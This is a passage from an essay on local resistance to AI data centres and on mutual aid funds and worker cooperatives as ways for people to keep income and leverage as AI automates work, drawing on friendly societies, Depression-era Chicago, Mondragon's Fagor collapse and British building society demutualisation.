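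The fuel cells still needed the pipeline, and in May federal regulators began a full review of its route. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the campus to get its first power in 2029, although Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver in the first half of 2027. They attribute the delay to the permit strategy, the missing pipeline, and organised opposition, which they think slowed every step. Residents can therefore take credit for only part of the delay. They have not stopped the campus, but if Oracle keeps to its new design, they and their allies in state offices will have helped to cut its planned pollution by more than 90%.

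### Turning protest into law

Opponents have also begun to write their demands into local law. On 3 November 2026, voters chose to limit data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved five full bans and twelve partial ones. In Wilmington, Ohio, they rejected four proposals to rezone residential land for industry. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement. Nine of the 40 results were non-binding.

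The measures in Grove City, Ohio, and Janesville, Wisconsin, may prove the most useful. Both require a public vote before certain large developments can go ahead, so residents do not have to persuade the council each time. A measure in Perry, Ohio, instead requires developers who want certain tax incentives to give the community financial guarantees.

Local governments have adopted more than 300 moratoriums (temporary bans on new projects), but many cover places where nobody plans to build. Harpersville, Alabama, had received no proposal when it passed one in August. Four Indiana counties with moratoriums had no data centres, and Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide ban in April, had less than 5 megawatts planned. Data Center Watch (2026) explains in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that early moratoriums give officials time to write rules before a developer arrives. That seems sensible, but it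 makes the number of moratoriums a poor measure of how much computing capacity they have prevented.

In July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year pause on state environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more. The law firm Linklaters notes that developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid. SemiAnalysis estimates that the order has delayed nearly 1 gigawatt so far.

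### How developers get round a local veto

A developer that fails to get permission can change the site or the design so that the project no longer needs it. In August 2025, after a campaign by the No Desert Data Center Coalition, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously not to annex the site of a proposed data centre called Project Blue, which would have used city water. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city, and switched to a design cooled mainly by air that did not need the city's water. The project continued, and in December state regulators approved its electricity contract.

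Elon Musk's company xAI avoided most of the usual wait in Memphis, Tennessee, by putting its Colossus computer in an empty factory in 2024. Gas turbines were running at the site before the county issued permits for them. Memphis Community Against Pollution, a group based in the mostly Black neighbourhoods nearby, fought the turbines, but the county health department approved 15 of them in July 2025. Because the computer was already in use, the group was asking officials to shut something down, which is harder than getting them to withhold a permit.

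Developers can also move projects to another district or country, and Gulf states are trying to attract them. Relocating is harder when nearby places object too. For example, Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a data centre in nearby Hermantown, Minnesota.

Higher levels of government could take away the local veto. When San Marcos became the first city in Texas to ban data centres, a state senator promised to challenge the ban (Hallas, 2026, *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge*). But state politicians answer to the same voters, and Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that most states are unlikely to help developers. Governors who once welcomed data centres now restrict them. In August, the governor of Texas ordered an audit that is delaying new grid connections by months.

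An override is more likely to come from the federal government. President Trump strongly supports data centres, and Congress has limited local zoning powers before, in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Overcash (2026) argues in *How Trump can fight data center bans* that the president already has the legal tools to override state moratoriums, though courts would have to decide whether he does. An override would be unpopular. Reason notes that repeated surveys have found large majorities against data centres in their own communities.

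Some communities want the money that data centres bring. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, gets more than a third of its general revenue from them and has used it to keep taxes on homes down. A county in that position has less reason to listen to residents who object, much as an oil state has less reason to listen to its taxpayers. Landowners may also welcome a developer who offers several times what their fields are worth. In Saline Township, landowners joined the lawsuit against their local government.

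### Influence over what AI does

A community that blocks a data centre still influences only where the company builds. The company can run the same AI model from another county and use it to replace workers in the town that turned it away. Zoning boards rule on traffic, noise, water and land use, and they usually have no authority to ask what the computers will do.

Local vetoes could affect AI as a whole only by slowing the growth of computing capacity, which is hard to do. If total capacity doubled every seven months, as the record capacity for a single site has, blocking a tenth of it would delay growth by about one month, and blocking half would delay it by seven. The delays would be shorter if companies rebuilt elsewhere or made their models more efficient. Opponents in New Mexico may delay one campus by two years, but the delay to the whole industry would be shorter.

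Most opponents aren't trying to slow AI. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs and local control among voters' main concerns. When a council refuses a single project, the effect is the same whether its objection is to noise or to AI. Practical complaints also bring in people who would never join a campaign about AI, which helps explain why the movement has supporters in both parties.

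Residents' reasons for opposing a data centre matter more once companies start to make offers. A resident who objects to higher bills may be satisfied if the developer pays for the new power lines. In July 2026 Trump promoted a Ratepayer Protection Pledge meant to keep data centre costs off household bills, and the White House expected to announce that 23 governors had signed it (Rowe, 2026, *Trump speaks about Ratepayer Protection Pledge*). If such promises hold, households will benefit, but one of the main reasons to vote no will also disappear. Companies can provide quieter fans, cooling that uses less water and cheaper power without changing how they use AI.

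The groups might outlast these complaints. Data Center Watch counted 396 active groups at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later, according to Fortune (2026). Many are probably too new to count as community networks, and a group formed to stop one building may dissolve after the vote. Homeowners' associations and older environmental groups are more likely to last, and their members now know how to read and challenge a permit application.

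Local opponents have also made the industry less secretive. Developers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements that hide the terms of a project, and sometimes the name of the company behind it. Some states have restricted these agreements after residents complained. Disclosure lets residents find out which company they are dealing with while it still needs their permission, but it gives them no control over what the company does with its AI.

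## Mutual aid as a fallback for people who lose income

Even if a town keeps out a data centre, some residents may lose their jobs to AI. Mutual aid, in which members of a group help one another from pooled money, goods or labour, could provide part of what they need to live on. It can also preserve some control, because people who have another way to get by can turn down a bad offer.

### Why a fallback gives people control

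Economists often model a bargain by supposing that each side gets what it would have had without a deal, and that the two then split whatever the deal adds. Suppose a worker's labour is worth 100 to an employer who has no other way to get the work done. A worker who would have 20 without the job would be paid 60, which is the 20 plus half of the remaining 80. If a mutual aid fund raises the worker's fallback to 40, the wage rises to 70, even if the worker never draws on the fund.

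The same reasoning applies to a delivery driver whose platform has cut its rates, or to somebody whose state benefits depend on keeping quiet. No mutual aid group could replace everything Kuwaitis lose along with their citizenship, but even a few months' food and rent would make the threat of losing it less frightening.

People can also gain from a bargain and still be worse off than they used to be. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models bargaining between humans and AI and compares a peaceful bargain with the world before AI, whereas earlier work mostly compared peace with war. A worker who accepts half their old wage because the alternative is no income is better off than if they had refused, but much worse off than a year earlier. A mutual aid fund gives workers a better alternative, so fewer of them have to take such deals.

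A mutual aid fund helps workers bargain only while the employer needs a person to do the job. Once a machine can do it for less than the worker's fallback income, the fund still keeps the worker out of poverty but no longer helps them win anything from the employer.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) identifies another limit. In its model, part of the harm from a firm's automation falls on other firms, through the market for their products. Bargaining between a firm and its own workers reduces excessive automation but can't end it, because the other firms aren't part of the bargain. Better-supported workers would therefore get better terms from their own employers, but firms in general would still automate too much.

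### How friendly societies and lodges worked

Before the welfare state, many working people in Britain had this kind of fallback through friendly societies. The societies had 6 million members in 1904, according to *The Friendly Planet* (Downing, 2015). Members paid regular dues to a local branch, usually called a lodge. The lodge gave them weekly sick pay when illness stopped them working and paid a funeral grant when they died. Other members visited the sick to cheer them up and to check that they really were ill. Many lodges also had a doctor, whom members usually elected, according to Mises Wiki's *Friendly society*.

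American lodges did similar work, and some also ran hospitals, orphanages and homes for the elderly. Beito (2000) estimates in *From Mutual Aid to Welfare State* that at least a third of adult American men belonged to a lodge in 1910. Lodges also reached people with little money. In New York City in 1909, 40% of families earning less than $1,000 a year had a member in a mutual aid society, according to the Mises Institute.

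The lodges governed themselves, at least in principle. Publicity for one American order, the Moose, described a workingman running a lodge meeting while his employer sat among the members. But in England, according to Downing's records, lodges grew larger and met less often from the mid-nineteenth century, few members attended, and a small clique did most of the recruiting. Many members could rely on their lodge for sick pay but had little part in running it.

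Lodges also excluded people. White American lodges refused Black men, according to VCU Libraries, so Prince Hall, an abolitionist in Boston, founded a separate Masonic lodge. Black Americans later built large orders of their own. One, the Independent Order of Saint Luke, opened a bank in Virginia in 1903 under Maggie Walker, the first Black woman to head an American bank. Women who disliked deferring to men in mixed lodges could join the Ladies of the Maccabees, but only if they were white.

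Lodges could also withhold benefits for habitual drunkenness or adultery, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Fraternal Lodges Supply Health Benefits*. A member who relied on the lodge might have been as wary of offending its officers as an employee is of offending a manager, though members could at least vote the officers out.

Many early societies charged too little and relied on young recruits' dues to pay for older members, which worked only while enough young people joined. Britain's largest orders improved their finances by charging older recruits more. In New Zealand's records from the 1870s and 1880s, Downing found that larger branches had more sickness claims per member, perhaps because members watched one another less closely or felt less obligation to the group. Small lodges could prevent false claims more easily, but a few serious illnesses could empty their funds.

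### Whether the state displaced a working system

Britain's National Insurance Act of 1911 made health insurance compulsory for manual workers and for other employees on low pay. Each week the employer bought a sevenpenny stamp and took fourpence of the cost from the worker's wage, and the state added a subsidy. A man who fell ill got 10 shillings a week for up to 26 weeks, and a woman got 7 shillings and sixpence. Workers chose an "approved society" to handle their insurance. Many chose friendly societies, but commercial insurers could also set up approved societies, and the insurers' thousands of agents already called at people's homes.

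Charles Loch, a leading figure in Victorian charity and an honorary Oddfellow, called the act the friendly societies' "death warrant", according to the Historical Association's *The world in 1913*. David Green, who has written several books on the societies, argues that the act destroyed their essence by separating the cash benefits from their moral and educational role. Beito makes a similar case about the United States. In the 1930s, for example, one fraternal society closed its orphanage because public money had become available for dependent children.

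Other historians think the state mostly filled gaps. The British scheme covered about 12 million workers in 1914, only 5 million of whom had previously been insured through a friendly society. Harris (2018), in *Social Policy by Other Means?*, argues that the societies were already struggling with commercial competition and changes in working-class culture, and that state welfare was more a response to these difficulties than their cause. The societies' members were also getting older, and some societies had ended up paying sick benefit to old people as a kind of pension, an expense they had never planned for.

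Downing tested the act's effects on 200 randomly chosen branches of the Foresters, another large order. New recruits rose from about 3% of members a year to about 5%, and sick days per member hardly changed. Many people who joined for the compulsory insurance bought extra cover. Downing calls this period an Indian summer because the Foresters' voluntary membership had been falling since 1902 and later began falling again.

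The timing of the American decline also counts against Beito. Emery (2000), in *Fraternal Societies*, a review of Beito's book, points out that the two largest orders paying sick benefits stopped requiring their lodges to offer them. The Knights of Pythias did so in the 1890s, and the Odd Fellows in 1925, after letting the benefit shrink for decades. Neither could have been reacting to government health insurance, which hardly existed then. Beito also blames doctors' associations, which by 1914 were punishing doctors in most cities for taking lodge contracts. That explanation fits the dates better, and it shows how a fallback can fail if the people who supply it refuse to cooperate.

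British friendly societies lost control over the compulsory part of their work in 1911. The government held the money, and its actuary decided whether a society had enough to offer better benefits. Under the National Insurance Act of 1946, the state took over this work and paid benefits directly from 1948. Membership of friendly societies then "fell off a cliff", according to a 2012 article in the Journal of Cultural Economy.

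Most people were better off because the new system covered everybody. The National Health Service borrowed from mutual aid. Its founder, Aneurin Bevan, had served on the hospital committee of a miners' medical society in Tredegar, Wales, according to Bristol Radical History Group's *Friendly Societies Against The Big Society*. But the change left some people with one fallback instead of two. A generous AI-funded income could have the same effect, since few people would keep paying dues to insure against a loss that the state already covered. If the state later cut the income, people would have to rebuild their mutual aid funds when they had the least money to contribute.

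### When many members lose work at once

Friendly societies mainly insured against sickness and death, which usually affect members independently. Unemployment is much harder to insure because a slump or a new technology can put many members out of work at once.

Suppose working members pay a share *d* of their income into a fund, a share *u* of members are out of work, and each of those receives a share *b* of a normal income. The fund balances when:

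d × (1 − u) = b × u

If dues are 2% and the benefit is 50%, the fund balances when about 3.8% of members are unemployed. The table shows the dues the fund needs as unemployment rises.

| Members out of work | Dues needed from those still working |
|---|---|
| 3.8% | 2% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 33% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% |

In the last row, working members end up with no more than members without work, so most would have little reason to stay in the fund. It would probably fail well before that point. At 20% unemployment, if a quarter of the working members left because they thought their own jobs were safe, the remaining workers would have to pay nearly 17%.

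*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) argues that people whose jobs AI has not yet affected underestimate the danger to themselves, and so don't give material support to those already losing work. If so, the people most eager to join a mutual aid fund would be those who expected to claim from it soon.

Savings help for a while. A fund that collects 2% of income when only 2% of its members are out of work saves almost 1% of its members' total normal income a year. After ten years, ignoring interest, these savings could cover the fund's shortfall at 20% unemployment for about 14 months. That might be enough for an ordinary recession, but not for permanent job losses.

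Having members in different occupations helps a fund only if those occupations don't lose jobs together. If half the members are nurses, with 2% out of work, and half are programmers, with 20% out of work, average unemployment is 11% and dues of about 6% are enough. If AI then raises unemployment among the nurses to 20% too, dues have to rise to 12.5%, the same as in a fund for programmers alone.

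Adding more trades has limited value for the same reason. If unemployment in each of *n* equally large trades has a standard deviation of σ, and any two trades have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation for the whole fund is σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With 25 trades and a σ of 5 percentage points, the fund's standard deviation is 1 point if the trades are unrelated, but 3.6 points if ρ is 0.5. At that correlation, it would stay above 3.5 points even with thousands of trades. A fund would gain more from members whose income does not depend on local wages, such as pensioners, landowners or supporters abroad like those who sent money to Solidarity.

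### Chicago in the Depression

Mutual aid organisations faced a similar shock in the Great Depression. Immigrants in Chicago had set up benefit societies that paid families after a death or injury, and one Lithuanian society also offered mortgages, according to the Encyclopedia of Chicago's *Mutual Benefit Societies*. Neighbourhood banks and building and loan associations, often run by people of the same nationality, held workers' savings and lent them money for houses. The historian Lizabeth Cohen describes in *Making a New Deal* how these arrangements failed in the 1930s.

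*Adrift in the Great Depression* (Cohen, 2014) describes an ironworker, John Norris, who put his life savings into a building with two apartments in 1927. He planned to pay off the rest from his wages, a tenant's rent and payments from his wife's boarders. Then he lost his job, and the boarders, who were no better off, left owing $300. Norris had several sources of income, but nearly all of them depended on people in Chicago having work.

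The banks had the same weakness. Only 35 of the 193 state-chartered banks in the city in June 1929 survived to June 1933, counting takeovers as failures (Postel-Vinay, 2016, *What caused Chicago bank failures in the Great Depression?*). State law usually stopped the small banks from opening branches, so they put their neighbours' savings into local property. Postel-Vinay found that banks with more mortgages tended to fail earlier, mainly because they couldn't turn the loans into cash when depositors wanted their money. Most of the loans were for only half the property's value, so many of these banks may have been sound but unable to pay their depositors.

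Nearly all the benefit societies handed out food at their halls until the Depression overwhelmed their resources. People then turned to the federal government. Between 1933 and 1935 it paid 87.6% of the cost of emergency relief in Chicago, while the city paid 1.4%, according to Cohen's *Workers Make a New Deal* (1999). Private spending on relief in Illinois fell from $8.3 million in 1932 to less than $1 million in 1935, partly because federal rules let only public agencies distribute the new money. Most charities, though, were glad to give up a job they could not afford.

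A federal agency also refinanced mortgages and saved more than half of the threatened homes in the area. The building and loan associations fared worse. One official complained that his association had received about 46 cents for every dollar it had in property. The agency also gave immigrant and Black neighbourhoods low ratings, which banks later used to deny people loans. So federal help rescued many families but weakened the organisations they had relied on.

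Some mutual lenders survived the Depression. Shelly Tenenbaum, who studied Jewish loan societies across the United States, found that none disbanded during that time and that some started then, according to J. Weekly, a Jewish newspaper in San Francisco. One likely reason is that many of them lent donated money, which no depositor could demand back. But a society can survive by making small loans and still be unable to support people who have no income.

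### Whether older ties helped the new organisations

Chicago's workers also turned to unions. In a 1937 survey, more than four-fifths of the city's less skilled workers wanted strong unions that all workers would join. Many joined the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), which recruited everyone in a factory, whatever their trade.

The older ties had often been an obstacle to this. A Polish burial club gave its members good reasons to trust other Poles, but not the Lithuanians working beside them. Employers had been able to set nationalities against one another, and Black workers against white. Jacobin's *By Emphasizing Unity Over Division, the CIO Birthed a New Labor Movement* (2024) explains Cohen's argument that the CIO succeeded partly by building a "culture of unity" to overcome the divisions that had doomed earlier campaigns.

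But the ties were useful once somebody connected them. The CIO's steel campaign sought support from immigrant lodges, which had halls, newspapers and officers whom people already knew. By then, many of the societies had also broadened their membership. They had often begun with people from a single village, but by the 1920s some took members from a whole nationality. Sharing a treasury with strangers from other provinces may have made it easier for members to join a union with people from other countries, though this is hard to prove.

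Politics changed in a similar way. In wards with many immigrants, turnout rose by two-thirds between 1924 and 1936, and nearly all the new voters chose the Democrats. Cohen thinks voting taught people to see federal help as something the government owed them. Black workers on federal job schemes faced discrimination, but they could complain to Washington, and officials sometimes acted.

People in Chicago therefore still had some power after mutual aid failed, because they replaced it with organisations that could make demands on employers and the federal government. But a union formed after AI had taken over most work would have much less to bargain with.

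### Mutual aid during Covid

Thousands of British neighbourhoods set up mutual aid groups within weeks of the first lockdown in March 2020. Volunteers mostly shopped for people who had to stay at home because they were ill, at risk or had met somebody infected. *How participation in Covid‐19 mutual aid groups affects subjective well‐being* notes that trouble getting supplies and loss of income were among the main reasons people broke isolation. Volunteers could deliver supplies in a few hours, but replacing lost income took money.

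Researchers have learned more about why people stayed involved than about how many groups lasted. Earlier studies of disasters had found that solidarity tends to fade even when people still need help. *More Than a COVID-19 Response* draws on interviews with 32 organisers between September 2020 and January 2021. The organisers linked continued involvement to regular meetings, care for the volunteers, and alliances with other local organisations. For *‘All together now’*, Cocking, Vestergren and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 people in south-east England, who liked that the groups were local and mutual and often said they intended to keep helping.

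Interviews like these can't provide a survival rate, and intentions are a poor substitute. The interviews also can't show whether the neediest streets got the most help. Somebody without a phone, or whose neighbours were all ill or working long shifts, could easily have gone without help.

The groups had another advantage that people losing work to AI might not. During the lockdown, the British government paid up to 80% of the wages of millions of furloughed workers, so many people had both free time and an income. Mass unemployment would give people the free time without the income. The groups did show how quickly neighbours can organise deliveries and find out who needs checking on. People could use the same skills to run a standing fund, but somebody would have to start paying into it before the emergency.

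### What local aid cannot supply

Members of a mutual aid group can look after one another's children, cook, repair things and sit with the sick, however little money they have. If they lose their jobs, they may have more time for this, and cheap AI could help them with medical questions or paperwork. But they cannot make more land, and they need somewhere to grow food or generate power.

Data centres and the owners of AI companies could outbid everyone else for land and electricity, which would push up rents and fuel bills. Food could also cost more, because making fertiliser and running farm machinery take energy.

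Suppose that housing, food and energy cost 40% of a normal income, so the 50% benefit from the fund described above covers them. If their prices rise by half, they cost 60%, and people living on the fund can no longer pay for them. With 20% of members out of work, the fund would have to raise dues from 12.5% to 15% to close the gap. Working members would also be paying the higher prices, so they would have 25% of their income left after dues and essentials, down from 47.5%.

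Chicago's families had this problem with their homes. Between 1930 and 1936, one in four nonfarm homes in the area was either foreclosed on or refinanced by the federal agency. Neighbours could take in a family that lost its house, and some groups of unemployed people physically stopped evictions, but they could not pay off thousands of mortgages. A group that already owns land, housing or an energy source is better protected, because its members do not have to buy all their essentials at the market price.

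## Cooperatives and shared ownership of automated production

Somebody who owns a useful machine can live on what it earns, even if nobody will pay for their work. So if AI moves income and control from workers to owners, people could try to become owners together. The usual way is to form a cooperative, a business that its workers, customers or residents own and govern, generally with one vote each. Members who owned the machines that replaced them would, in principle, keep an income and a say in how the business used those machines.

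### Income, votes and what members would own

Owning a firm normally means having the right to control it and to receive its profits. *Mutuality and Corporate Governance* (Cook, Deakin and Hughes, 2001) draws on the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, who argued that these rights tend to go together because people who control a firm but can't share in its profits have little reason to run it profitably.

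The right to a share of profits and the right to a say in how a company is run don't always go together. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, but the dividend gives them no vote in any oil company. A national income paid out of AI profits would likewise give the people who depended on it no vote in the companies behind it. German works councils are closer to the opposite case, since they give employees a say in running a plant they don't own. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) found that these councils reduced existing workers' risk of losing their jobs when a plant brought in robots.

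What the members own also matters. A business that uses AI depends on a model, data and computing power, and a different company may own each. A translators' cooperative might own its name, client list and office but rent the model from a developer that can raise the price or start selling translations itself. The translators would then have votes in the cooperative, but most of its profits would go to the developer.

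### How Mondragon shares profits and jobs

The best-known attempt at large-scale shared ownership is Mondragon, a group of worker cooperatives in Spain's Basque Country that has about 70,000 workers. José María Arizmendiarrieta, a Catholic priest, set up its first business in the mid-1950s with five former students of a technical college he had started. The business made stoves.

Each cooperative is a separate company. New members invest some of their own money, and the members elect a council that appoints the managers. The ratio between a chief executive's pay and a worker's is 6 to 1, compared with 70 to 1 in large listed Spanish firms, according to an interview published by the Great Transition Initiative. YES! Magazine's *Mondragón and the System Problem* puts it at around 9 to 1 in a few of the larger cooperatives. Part of the profit goes into reserves that belong to the cooperative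 as a whole, and part into members' individual capital accounts, which they can normally draw on only when they leave.

The cooperatives also insure one another. *Inter-Cooperation Mechanisms in Mondragon* (Arando and Arenaza Bengoa, 2018) describes how profitable cooperatives in the Fagor group, a cluster in one valley, put 15–35% of their profits into a pool that covered the others' losses. Cooperatives across Mondragon also paid 10% of their profits into a central fund for new projects and for members of the group in trouble. Another fund could cover up to half of an industrial cooperative's losses. Mondragon's own bank, now called Laboral Kutxa, pays a larger share of its profits into these funds than the other cooperatives do. In the early decades it also lent them local savings, but regulators now forbid it to favour them over other borrowers.

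If a cooperative has too many workers, Lagun Aro, the group's welfare fund, looks for jobs elsewhere in the group for those it doesn't need. Members without work can receive 80% of their pay for up to two years while they wait. The founders set up Lagun Aro because Spain's social security system did not cover cooperative members.

### The failure of Fagor

Fagor Electrodomésticos, which made household appliances, was the group's oldest cooperative and its largest industrial one. In 2005 it bought 90% of a French rival, Brandt, for €162 million, mostly with borrowed money. This made it Europe's fifth-largest appliance maker, with about 11,000 workers, but its debts rose to 81% of its assets. Demand for new kitchens then collapsed along with Spain's housing market. Fagor's sales fell by a third between 2007 and 2012, while Asian competitors pushed prices down. Other manufacturers quickly moved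 production to cheaper countries, but Fagor still did about two-thirds of its manufacturing in expensive ones.

The rest of Mondragon spent heavily to save Fagor. The group's funds provided €300 million in loans, guarantees and capital, and members of the other Fagor cooperatives took pay cuts of around 10%. One executive estimated that each of these members gave up between €15,000 and €26,000 in all. In May 2013 the group agreed to lend another €70 million. That autumn Fagor asked for €170 million more, according to NCEO's *Mondragon's Fagor Cooperative Declares Bankruptcy*, and the group refused.

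When Fagor closed, 1,895 members lost their jobs. Workers at its subsidiary Edesa staged a lock-in to resist the layoffs, as Fortune (2013) reported. Mondragon opened an employment office that matched people's skills to vacancies across the group. By December 2016, 1,012 of the members had temporary or permanent posts in other cooperatives, 526 had retired early, and 212 worked for a company that had bought some of Fagor's plants. The remaining 145 were in none of these groups. Members who had invested in Fagor still lost their capital.

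This was remarkable in a country where about a quarter of the workforce was unemployed in 2013. But non-members bore some of the burden. The employment office asked cooperatives to plan for the end of temporary workers' contracts so that Fagor's members could fill the vacancies. Workers abroad did worse. Eurofound, an EU agency, counted 5,630 Fagor employees worldwide, only about 2,000 of them in Spain, and the company's French and Polish subsidiaries also filed for bankruptcy.

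Arando and Arenaza Bengoa blame the market more than the cooperative model for Fagor's closure. They concede that Mondragon's generosity may have hidden from Fagor's members how serious the trouble was. Mondragon has since decided to attach more conditions to its help.

The transfers worked because other cooperatives were hiring. If AI cut jobs in most of them at once, Mondragon would have the same problem as a mutual aid fund whose members all lose work together. The group also can't make its strong cooperatives stay. In December 2022, the members of the lift maker Orona, which had taken in some of Fagor's workers, voted to leave, as did the members of the industrial group ULMA.

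### How other cooperatives cope

Fagor's closure was unusual enough to make news around the world. Burdín (2013), in *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?*, followed 29,125 Uruguayan firms that opened between 1997 and 2009, including 223 managed by their workers. Among firms that started with at least six workers, the worker-managed ones had a 29% lower risk of closing at any given time, even after Burdín allowed for their lower taxes. The advantage came from services, and there was no significant difference in manufacturing or transport.

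Burdín suggests that cooperatives do better in services because service firms need less capital. AI could remove this advantage if such firms had to buy expensive systems to compete. It could also help cooperatives by letting five people with a cheap subscription do work that once needed a large company.

Cooperatives are rare. Ivanovski (2025) puts the number of worker-members at 11.1 million, or about 0.3% of the world's workforce. Olsen (2013), in *The Relative Survival of Worker Cooperatives and Barriers to Their Creation*, argues that this is because people start so few of them, since most workers have little wealth and find it hard to borrow. This suggests that people would struggle to set up cooperatives after losing their wages.

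In hard times, cooperatives tend to cut pay and keep jobs. *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms* (Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi, 2006) found that in Italy between 1982 and 1994, cooperatives' wages were 14% lower than those of conventional firms and varied more, while their employment varied less. *When workers get to choose* (Magne and Pérotin, 2026) found the same pattern in France. Magne and Pérotin point out that employees of a conventional firm have reason to doubt a manager who says that only a pay cut can save their jobs, while members of a cooperative make the decision themselves and share the profits. But the extra job security in French cooperatives went mainly to men and to people in low-skilled jobs.

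Cooperatives may pay less because they attract different workers or operate in poorer areas, not because they are bad employers. Benveniste (2026), in *Buying Out the Means of Production*, tried to account for this by comparing Italian firms bought by their workers with similar firms that restructured under ordinary owners. Basic wages fell by about 9%, but profit shares roughly made up for it. Highly paid staff lost the most. Employment dropped by 36% in the first year, probably because many people did not want to risk their unemployment benefits on the new firm, but recovered afterwards. Productivity did not suffer. Assets per worker were 21% lower. This estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect, but a real shortfall would be a serious weakness if cooperatives had to compete with rivals that were buying machines.

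These studies mostly cover recessions and ordinary changes in demand. A pay cut makes sense as a way to wait for customers to return, but waiting does not help against a machine that keeps getting cheaper.

### Competing with an automated rival

A cooperative with revenue of 100 a year might spend 60 on its members' pay and 35 on everything else, such as rent and materials. If an automated rival enters the market, the cooperative has to match its prices to keep its customers. If prices fall by 10%, revenue drops to 90, which leaves 55 for pay. The members can break even by cutting their pay by about 8%, a little less than the other Fagor cooperatives accepted. If prices fall by 30%, only 35 is left for pay, a cut of about 42% that few households could live with for long.

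Now suppose the cooperative can rent the same technology as its rival for 15 a year, and the technology replaces all of the members' work. The table shows how much the members would get from the business in total, as pay or dividends, if it sold the same amount as before.

| Fall in prices | If members keep doing the work | If the cooperative automates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 50 |
| 10% | 55 | 40 |
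| 30% | 35 | 20 |
| 50% | 15 | 0 |

Automating always costs the members 15, because they pay for the technology with money they could have paid themselves, but they no longer have to work for what remains. After a 30% fall in prices, they can earn 35 by working full time or receive 20 without working. Automation is the better choice if together they can earn more than 15 elsewhere, a quarter of their old pay. Closing the business also frees them to look for other work, but they lose the 20 and have only what they can get for the assets.

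However, the dividends may not last. The rival also has costs of 50, so it can halve its prices before it loses money. If enough firms rent the same technology, competition will push prices towards cost and the dividends towards zero. Members benefit as customers from cheaper goods, but they still need money to buy them. A cooperative can rely on dividends only if it owns something that its competitors can't easily copy, such as farmland, a harbour, a power plant or a name that people trust.

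Members who automate their cooperative also give up the leverage that came from their work. They can still vote to switch the machines off, but rivals with the same machines could usually supply their customers instead. A government can also seize machines, which it could not do with the members' skills, so their income then depends on courts and police who respect their ownership.

It is also unclear who could join such a cooperative. It would need no new workers, and each new member would take a share of the dividends, so existing members would have the same reason to keep people out as citizens of the Gulf states do. Within two generations, the owners might be a small group of heirs.

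The law can make this harder still, because it is written for members who work. In Italy, employee-members must hold at least two-thirds of the votes in a worker cooperative. They receive most of the distributed profit as a "labour dividend", while the law caps what anyone can earn on shares. If the last worker left, nobody could hold those votes or receive that dividend. Residents or customers may be better owners for highly automated businesses, because people keep living in a town and buying groceries after they stop working. Kuwait's supermarket cooperatives, for example, belonged to their customers.

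### How members lose control

Cooperatives find it hard to raise money for large investments. Burdín explains that most members of Uruguayan cooperatives own their firm collectively and have no shares to sell when they leave. A member who will retire in three years therefore has little reason to vote for a machine that takes ten years to pay for itself. Members who do invest risk both their savings and their jobs on the same firm. Outsiders are wary too, because members could pay themselves generous wages instead of repaying a loan. Investors may ask for voting rights in return for the risk, and Italian law lets them hold up to a third of the votes.

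Growth also tempts members to hire employees instead of admitting new members. Ten members who share a profit of 100 get 10 each. If they take on ten more people and the profit rises to 150, they will get 7.50 each if the newcomers become members, but 15 each if the newcomers are ordinary employees. Partly for this reason, Uruguay limits the number of permanent employees to 20% of the number of members. Mondragon's cooperatives expanded abroad largely through subsidiaries whose workers were not members. Bretos, Errasti and Marcuello studied plants belonging to two of these cooperatives in Brazil, China, Slovakia, France and Poland, and found that job security, training and fair pay varied between sites. With AI, a cooperative can even expand without employing anyone who might ask for a vote.

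Members also rely on managers who understand the business better than they do. Fagor's members elected the council that oversaw its debts, but the council and other internal bodies didn't respond firmly enough to the crisis. Mondragon has since considered having outside experts advise such councils. Experts could have warned Fagor about its borrowing, but members who can't judge the advice may have even less control.

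Finally, members can vote to sell the cooperative. If the law lets them divide up everything that earlier generations of members saved, they may gain more from the sale than from years of membership.

### How Britain's building societies became banks

Building societies are British lenders that belong to their savers and borrowers. The first, Ketley's in Birmingham, dates from 1775. Its members paid in regularly and used the money to build houses, which they allocated by lottery. Later societies became permanent and took deposits from people who only wanted to save. By the mid-1990s the societies had reportedly built up £16 billion in reserves.

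Each member had one vote but almost no way to get at these reserves, because winding up a healthy society was extremely difficult. So joining one to make a quick profit made little sense. Cook and colleagues think this arrangement suited people with modest incomes, who got safe savings and cheap long-term loans.

The Building Societies Act of 1986 let a society become a company if three-quarters of its voting savers and a majority of its voting borrowers agreed. Experts expected a handful of conversions at most. The Act limited certain rights to people who had been members for at least two years, to discourage others from joining just to collect a windfall. But when Abbey National converted in 1989, a judge allowed it to give free shares to newer members too. After that, speculators known as carpetbaggers opened accounts, often with the minimum of £100, at any society that looked likely to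 convert.

Most of the large building societies had left the sector by the end of 1997. Conversions and takeovers between 1995 and 1999 removed two-thirds of the sector's 1994 assets. *Windfalls will be saved not spent* (Treanor, 1997) reported a forecast that 19 million people would receive shares worth £21 billion. According to The Independent, the Bank of England later that year put total windfalls at £36 billion, and nearly 900,000 Northern Rock savers got shares worth £2,315 each.

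The money came partly from reserves that earlier members had built up. Co-op News' *The big bang; how demutualisation of building societies failed* objects that those members, being dead, could not vote, and that the boards ignored future members' interests. Managers had their own reasons to favour conversion. The chief executive of Cheltenham & Gloucester stood to receive share options worth four times his basic salary when Lloyds Bank took it over.

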